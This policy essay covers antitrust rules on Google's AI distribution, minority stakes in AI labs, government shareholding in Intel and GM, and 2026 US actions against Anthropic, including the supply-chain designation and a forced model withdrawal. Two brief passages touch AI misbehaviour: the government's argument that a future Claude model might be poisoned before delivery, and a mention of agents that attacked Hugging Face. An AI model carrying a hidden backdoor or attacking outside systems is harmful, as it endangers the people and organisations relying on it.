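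The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets rules for how Google distributes its own AI products:

- Google may not require phone makers to install its AI products in order to license its app store, Google Play.
- It may not pay phone makers or mobile carriers to keep competing AI products off their devices.
- Contracts that require companies to distribute Google's AI products may last no more than a year.
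- Google must give qualified competitors some of its search data at marginal cost, and they may use it in their own AI products.

The order does not prohibit Google from owning or buying shares in Anthropic. It may help Anthropic, because a phone maker could install Claude without losing its payments from Google. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

### Whether the deals avoid the law or create competition

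An earlier FTC study, which the staff report summarises, found 616 deals that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft completed between 2010 and 2019 without having to notify the authorities. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but did not have to be reported for other reasons. Critics suspect that large technology companies design their deals to escape merger review, but these figures do not prove it, since most of the 616 deals were small and companies have no duty to report exempt deals.

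The evidence on the AI partnerships is also mixed. Non-voting shares exempted Google and Amazon from the US notification rules and helped Google in the UK. But Anthropic had its own reason to sell non-voting shares, since it did not want investors to control its decisions. Microsoft's case is more suspicious because it gave up its observer seat and some of its exclusive rights while the CMA was investigating. But the changes also made OpenAI more independent, which is what a competition authority would want.

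The investors reply that their money created competition. Amazon said it was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI" (The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). Strong evidence supports this. Few other investors could have supplied both billions of dollars and enough computing power in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI now compete with Google, Microsoft and Amazon for customers. Mehta also cited investment in AI start-ups as a threat to traditional search (Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*). Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objects that none of these rivals has a customer base close to Google's, and that Google is adding AI to all its products.

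A minority stake weakens competition much less than a takeover would. Suppose Google raises Gemini's price and loses customers who had brought it $100 million in profit, and half of that profit goes to Anthropic. Google's 13.4% stake gives it a claim on $6.7 million of Anthropic's gain, while full ownership would give it the whole $50 million. The stake therefore offsets only a small part of the profit Google loses when customers leave.

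The investors' argument is weaker for cloud computing. Large spending commitments can keep the labs' business away from smaller cloud companies, which need big customers to grow. The argument also doesn't justify some of the conditions attached to the money. Anthropic needed capital and chips to compete with Google, but it did not need Google or Amazon to see its confidential business information.

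Forcing investors to sell would probably do more harm than good while the labs need so much capital. A duty to report large non-voting stakes and any related supply contracts would be a small burden by comparison, and it would let the authorities examine the terms before a deal closes, when the companies can still change them easily.

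## When the government is owner, customer and regulator

The US government owns shares in Intel, buys its chips, pays it grants and decides which of its products may be exported. Officials might treat Intel leniently, or its competitors more harshly, to protect the value of those shares. Competition authorities don't have this incentive with Anthropic, because they gain nothing when Google's stake in it rises in value.

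The evidence that this happens is patchy. It is much clearer that a government can put severe pressure on a company without owning a stake in it, as it did to Anthropic twice in 2026.

### How a stake could change a public decision

For ownership to distort regulation, several things have to happen in turn:

1. The government owns enough of a company to gain noticeably when its value rises.
2. An official makes a decision that affects this value, such as granting an export licence, awarding a contract, judging a safety test or setting a fine.
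3. The official cares about the stake, or answers to someone who does.
4. The official decides differently as a result.
5. No court or legislature corrects the decision.

Suppose the government owned 5% of an AI lab worth $1 trillion, roughly what OpenAI has suggested, and also tested the lab's models before release. The testers find that a new model is unusually good at hacking and ask for a two-month delay. If the delay lowered the lab's value by 4%, the government would lose $2 billion on its shares. The testers' superiors could put pressure on them without ordering them to pass the model, just by asking whether two weeks might be enough.

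However, the stake may be too small to matter. If Intel's share price rose by 10%, the government's shares would gain about $2.5 billion, roughly three hours of federal spending.

The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it taxes profits at 21%. A stake also gives it a reason to prefer one company to its competitors. Suppose Intel and AMD both want an export order that would bring the winner $1 billion in profit. The government collects $210 million in tax whoever wins. If Intel wins, a 9% stake also gives the government a claim on about $71 million of the remaining profit.

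Officials may care more about the shares than one would expect from these sums, since a rising share price is easy to boast about. President Trump publicly put a value on the Intel stake within three days of the deal.

Regulators have less reason to care about the government's shares when the president can't easily dismiss their leaders, but such regulators make few of the relevant decisions. The Commerce Department grants export licences and the Defense Department awards military contracts, and the president can dismiss both secretaries at will. Even the Federal Trade Commission has become less independent. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

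### Evidence from power plants, hospitals and water utilities

The best statistical evidence on the question comes from environmental law. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities that provide the same services under the same federal rules. For air pollution, they studied 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) between 2000 and 2011. For drinking water, they studied 4,277 utilities (89% government-owned) between 2010 and 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people.

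A simple comparison could mislead, because public hospitals may be older or serve poorer areas. The two political scientists therefore used regressions that controlled for each facility's characteristics and past violations, the county's income and population, and differences between states and years.

| Measure | Publicly owned facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
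| Any violation of air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious violation of air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

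Most of these differences are small in absolute terms. Public ownership lowered a violator's chance of being fined by about five percentage points. It raised a power plant or hospital's chance of breaking the air rules in a given year by about one percentage point.

The study's evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is stronger than its evidence that regulators are lenient with them. Only one of the three enforcement results is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that significance matters less here because their data cover nearly every facility in the country. That argument is fair when the results are used to describe those years, but weaker when they are used to predict how regulators will behave elsewhere. When Konisky and Teodoro added other kinds of facility to the air analysis, the difference in violations also stopped being significant.

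Konisky put the finding more strongly in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), saying that when public facilities break the rules "the government is less likely to come down hard on them". But he warned against simplistic conclusions.

The study is hard to apply to Intel. Only 137 of the 4,329 publicly owned facilities belonged to the federal government, and most of the others belonged to towns, counties and other local bodies. The federal and state officials who enforced the law usually had no stake in the facilities they judged, so a wish to protect an investment can't explain much of their leniency.

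Konisky and Teodoro explain it politically instead. A fine on a town's water utility falls on the public that the regulator is supposed to serve. The regulator can't realistically close the utility, and the town may have allies who can get the penalty overturned. But private shareholders would bear more than 90% of a fine on Intel, and competitors could replace Intel in many markets. Intel does have powerful allies in Washington, so that part of the explanation could apply to it.

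The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power producer owned by the federal government, is an older case in the literature that comes closer to a federal company. It lost in court when environmental law blocked its Tellico Dam, but Congress then exempted the dam.

### General Motors from 2009 to 2013

The federal government once owned far more of General Motors than it now owns of Intel. In 2009 the Treasury put about $50 billion into the carmaker and received 61% of the company that emerged from bankruptcy. The Obama administration called itself a reluctant shareholder and promised to leave management alone, vote only on major questions such as the choice of directors, and sell as soon as practical. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of roughly $10.5 billion.

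The administration replaced GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009, when it was still only a lender. GM needed more federal money to survive, and the administration made his departure one of the conditions for providing it.

Another federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulated the safety of GM's cars and those of its competitors throughout this period. Critics suspected it of favouring GM in several cases:

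- In 2010 the agency fined Toyota $48.8 million for recalling dangerous cars too slowly. Some of Toyota's defenders thought the government was hurting a competitor of its own company. But Toyota paid a further $1.2 billion in March 2014 to settle a criminal investigation into its handling of the defects, when the government no longer owned any of GM.
- In June 2011 a Chevrolet Volt, GM's new plug-in car, caught fire three weeks after a government crash test. The public did not learn of the fire until November. Republicans in Congress accused the agency of protecting GM, while the agency said it had needed time to find the cause.
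- The agency's staff decided in 2010 not to investigate airbag failures in GM cars with a faulty ignition switch, which GM later linked to 124 deaths. They had made the same decision in 2007, two years before the government owned any shares.

The delay over the Volt looks the most suspicious, but an agency might also hesitate to publicise a fire it could not yet explain. The ignition switch case is better evidence that the regulator was weak than that it was biased.

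Tax law provides a much clearer example. A company can normally subtract past losses from its taxable profits, but a change of ownership sharply limits how much it can subtract. GM had about $45 billion in past losses. The Treasury, which writes tax guidance and also held the GM shares, announced that the limit would not apply to stakes it had acquired in its rescues. At the 35% tax rate of the time, the losses could save GM up to about $16 billion in taxes.

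The government gave up tax revenue and gained value in its shares, so part of the money only moved from one public account to another. But the other owners of GM received almost 40% of the benefit, and Ford, which had not taken a rescue, got nothing. This is the distortion the theory predicts, and the same department held the stake and wrote the rule.

### Intel since August 2025

No published study appears to have tested whether federal agencies have treated Intel more leniently since the government became a shareholder. The government has held its stake for only fifteen months. US law also keeps most export-licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot compare how quickly the Commerce Department answers Intel and AMD.

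The arrangement itself gives some reason for concern, because the Commerce Department both holds the Intel shares and runs the office that grants export licences. At GM, by contrast, the Treasury held the shares and the Transportation Department regulated the cars.

The 25% tariff on licensed chip sales to China may give the government a larger conflict of interest than its shares in chip firms. If Nvidia sells $1 billion of these chips, the tariff could bring the government up to $250 million. If Intel made the same sales at a 30% profit margin, a 9% stake would give the government a claim on only $27 million before tax. An official who cared only about federal income would have a far stronger reason to approve Nvidia's licence.

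### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government owned no part of Anthropic in February 2026 but still tried to cut it off from much of the economy. The dispute began over how the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, could use Claude. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

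On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

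Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell to the military and provide most of Anthropic's cloud capacity.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. The law Hegseth cited defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, told the company by email that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract.

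Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation went beyond what the law allows. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and the government's lawyers eventually argued that a future version might be poisoned before delivery. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

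Her ruling depends on whether the government is acting as a customer or as a sovereign. As a customer, the department may choose another supplier, and it has some leeway even when it reacts to a contractor's speech. But ordering every agency and every military contractor to shun a company is an exercise of sovereign power that no ordinary customer has. The ruling left the department free to stop using Claude. Michael had said in June that the department's move to other systems was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reported.

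The ruling didn't settle the matter, because the department had also relied on a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Anthropic had to challenge in a different court. This is why Michael could say a week after Lin's judgment that Anthropic was still a designated risk (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

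On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Two of the three judges thought the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They left it to Hegseth to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

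On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run, but Lin's judgment blocks the wider boycott.

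The boycott was the more dangerous part. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and the company told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic could probably have survived that loss, a fairly small part of its revenue, but losing its cloud suppliers would have been much worse.

### The June order to withdraw two models

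On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a quicker method, export controls, to force Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The models returned on 1 July.

The Brennan Center (2026) described the order as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. An export control can affect Americans too, because US rules may treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic probably withdrew the models for everyone because it could hardly have checked every user's nationality overnight.

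Then, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations vetted by the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The treatment of OpenAI makes it less likely that the administration acted only out of hostility to Anthropic, although hostility may still have affected how abruptly it acted.

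In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration had not published the framework by October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could also show a model to a foreign government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of politics, also describes it as an involuntary system of approval.

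They are right about how the system works in practice, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably treat a request from the same government as mandatory.

The system's legality is less clear. Just Security points out that the executive order cites no law allowing compulsory licensing, and expects courts to stop any attempt to impose it. But the Commerce Department based its June order on its export powers, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Anthropic would probably have found that order harder to challenge than the Pentagon's designation.

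A power to stop dangerous releases can be justified, and Anthropic has argued that the government should have one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects to how the administration used this power, calling the result arbitrary and imposed after the fact. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. This is the stronger criticism, because a developer cannot prepare for a standard it hasn't seen.

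### What shares would have added

An ordinary minority stake would have been nearly useless to the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, because it could not have used five percent of the shares to force the company to change its contract terms. A golden share would not have helped much either, since the holder can veto a new policy but cannot make the company abandon an existing one. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which does not require the government to own shares.

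A stake might instead have made the government more careful. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, so a 5% stake would have been worth $19 billion. A boycott that reduced the company's value by a tenth would have cost the government $1.9 billion. That loss could have given the Treasury a reason to object, though officials willing to cut off a supplier they had praised might not have listened. In June a stake would have had even less effect. If the withdrawal cost Anthropic $500 million in profit, the government's 5% share of that loss would have been $25 million.

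Ownership of other companies could have been more useful to the government, because the more companies it controls, the more customers it can take away from a firm it dislikes. Lin's judgment covers the Federal Housing Finance Agency as a regulator, but not as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies it has run since 2008, because Anthropic did not contest that point. The agency might therefore be able to make both companies drop Claude, even though it is barred from carrying out the president's boycott itself.

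The government can also use its regulatory power to get shares. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration which must approve models before release can extract concessions from the labs. It gives the example of a condition on a model's output, but the government could also ask for stock, as it did when it approved the sale of US Steel. No such demand is publicly known to have accompanied the June order.

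### Safeguards for state shareholding

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, advises governments to keep their role as owner separate from their role as regulator. The US, Britain and Norway have done this to very different degrees.

| Stake | Who holds it | Votes | Exit | Does the holder regulate the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Commerce Department | With Intel's board, with limited exceptions | No deadline | Yes, through export licences |
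| GM, 2009–2013 | Treasury | On major questions only | As soon as practical | On tax, but not on car safety |
| Royal Bank of Scotland, later NatWest | UK Government Investments and its predecessor | Held at arm's length from ministers | Sold in stages until May 2025 | No |
| Norway's foreign investments | A unit of the central bank | Published before shareholder meetings | None needed | Generally not, since the companies are abroad |

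A separate holding body is probably the most useful of these protections. UK Government Investments, a company owned by the British Treasury, acts as the shareholder in many state-owned businesses. Its staff can concentrate on an investment's value, while the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise banks under their own legal duties. If the US moved its Intel shares to a similar body, the officials who grant export licences would no longer work for the department that profits from the shares. But the president could still give orders to both the officials and the holding body, so the body would need directors with fixed terms.

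Norway's oil fund, worth about $2 trillion, is normally barred from holding more than 10% of a company's votes, and it avoids most of the conflict by buying shares only abroad. The US can't do the same with Intel or the leading American labs. Norway's treatment of Equinor, its national oil company, is a better model. The trade ministry manages the state's 67% stake, while the energy ministry is responsible for oil licences.

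Non-voting shares would stop the government from choosing a company's directors, and would have avoided the dispute over Intel's voting arrangement. But the government would still be tempted to favour the company, because non-voting shares rise in value just as voting shares do.

An exit date limits how long the temptation lasts. A single deadline is risky because it could force the government to sell after a crash, and other investors might sell first to avoid the fall in price from the government's sale. Britain reduced both problems by selling much of its NatWest stake in small amounts on the stock market over several years. The Commerce Department could do something similar with Intel, within the limits of the share agreement.

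Recusal, where an official steps aside from a decision, works for individuals. For example, it would be sensible to keep David Shapiro, the government's appointee to US Steel's board, away from decisions on steel tariffs. But federal conflict-of-interest law mainly concerns the private financial interests of officials and their families, so it does not stop an official from favouring a company because the government owns part of it. A department also cannot step aside when only it can grant a licence.

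The government could publish the agreements with little effort. Paisner could challenge the Intel deal in detail because Intel had to file the terms with the securities regulator. Nobody outside the government can examine the research stakes or the framework for access to AI models in the same way. Publication would be even more useful if the Commerce Department also reported how long it takes to decide on licences for companies it partly owns and for their competitors.

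### Whether ownership could improve oversight

Some supporters of public ownership think a government shareholder would be a better watchdog. A regulator usually learns what a company chooses or has to report, while a director sees its plans before it acts. A public representative on OpenAI's board in the summer of 2026 could have asked, before the company was ready to announce anything, about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A voting shareholder can also object to a risky plan that no law forbids. This argument has some force in the US, where no federal law clearly requires AI developers to submit their models for testing.

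The Intel stake came without a board seat, so it offers none of these benefits. Even a seat may not be enough. The British government owns the whole Post Office and has had a representative on its board since 2012. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over losses that its faulty accounting software had created. Even with a government representative on the board, it took a lawsuit by 555 of the managers that ended in 2019 to establish that the software was unreliable.

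Volkswagen is a closer comparison to a listed AI company. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of its votes and two seats on its supervisory board, but American researchers and regulators, who had no stake in the company, exposed its cheating on diesel emissions tests in 2015. Despite the state's stake, prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, and the money went to the state's budget. As the owner of about 12% of the company, the state bore only around €120 million of the cost.

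A government director would also owe duties to the company and might not be free to pass the company's secrets to a regulator. The government can get much of the same information without owning shares, as its access to unreleased models already shows. A law requiring labs to report serious incidents would apply to every developer in the country, whether or not the government owned shares in it.
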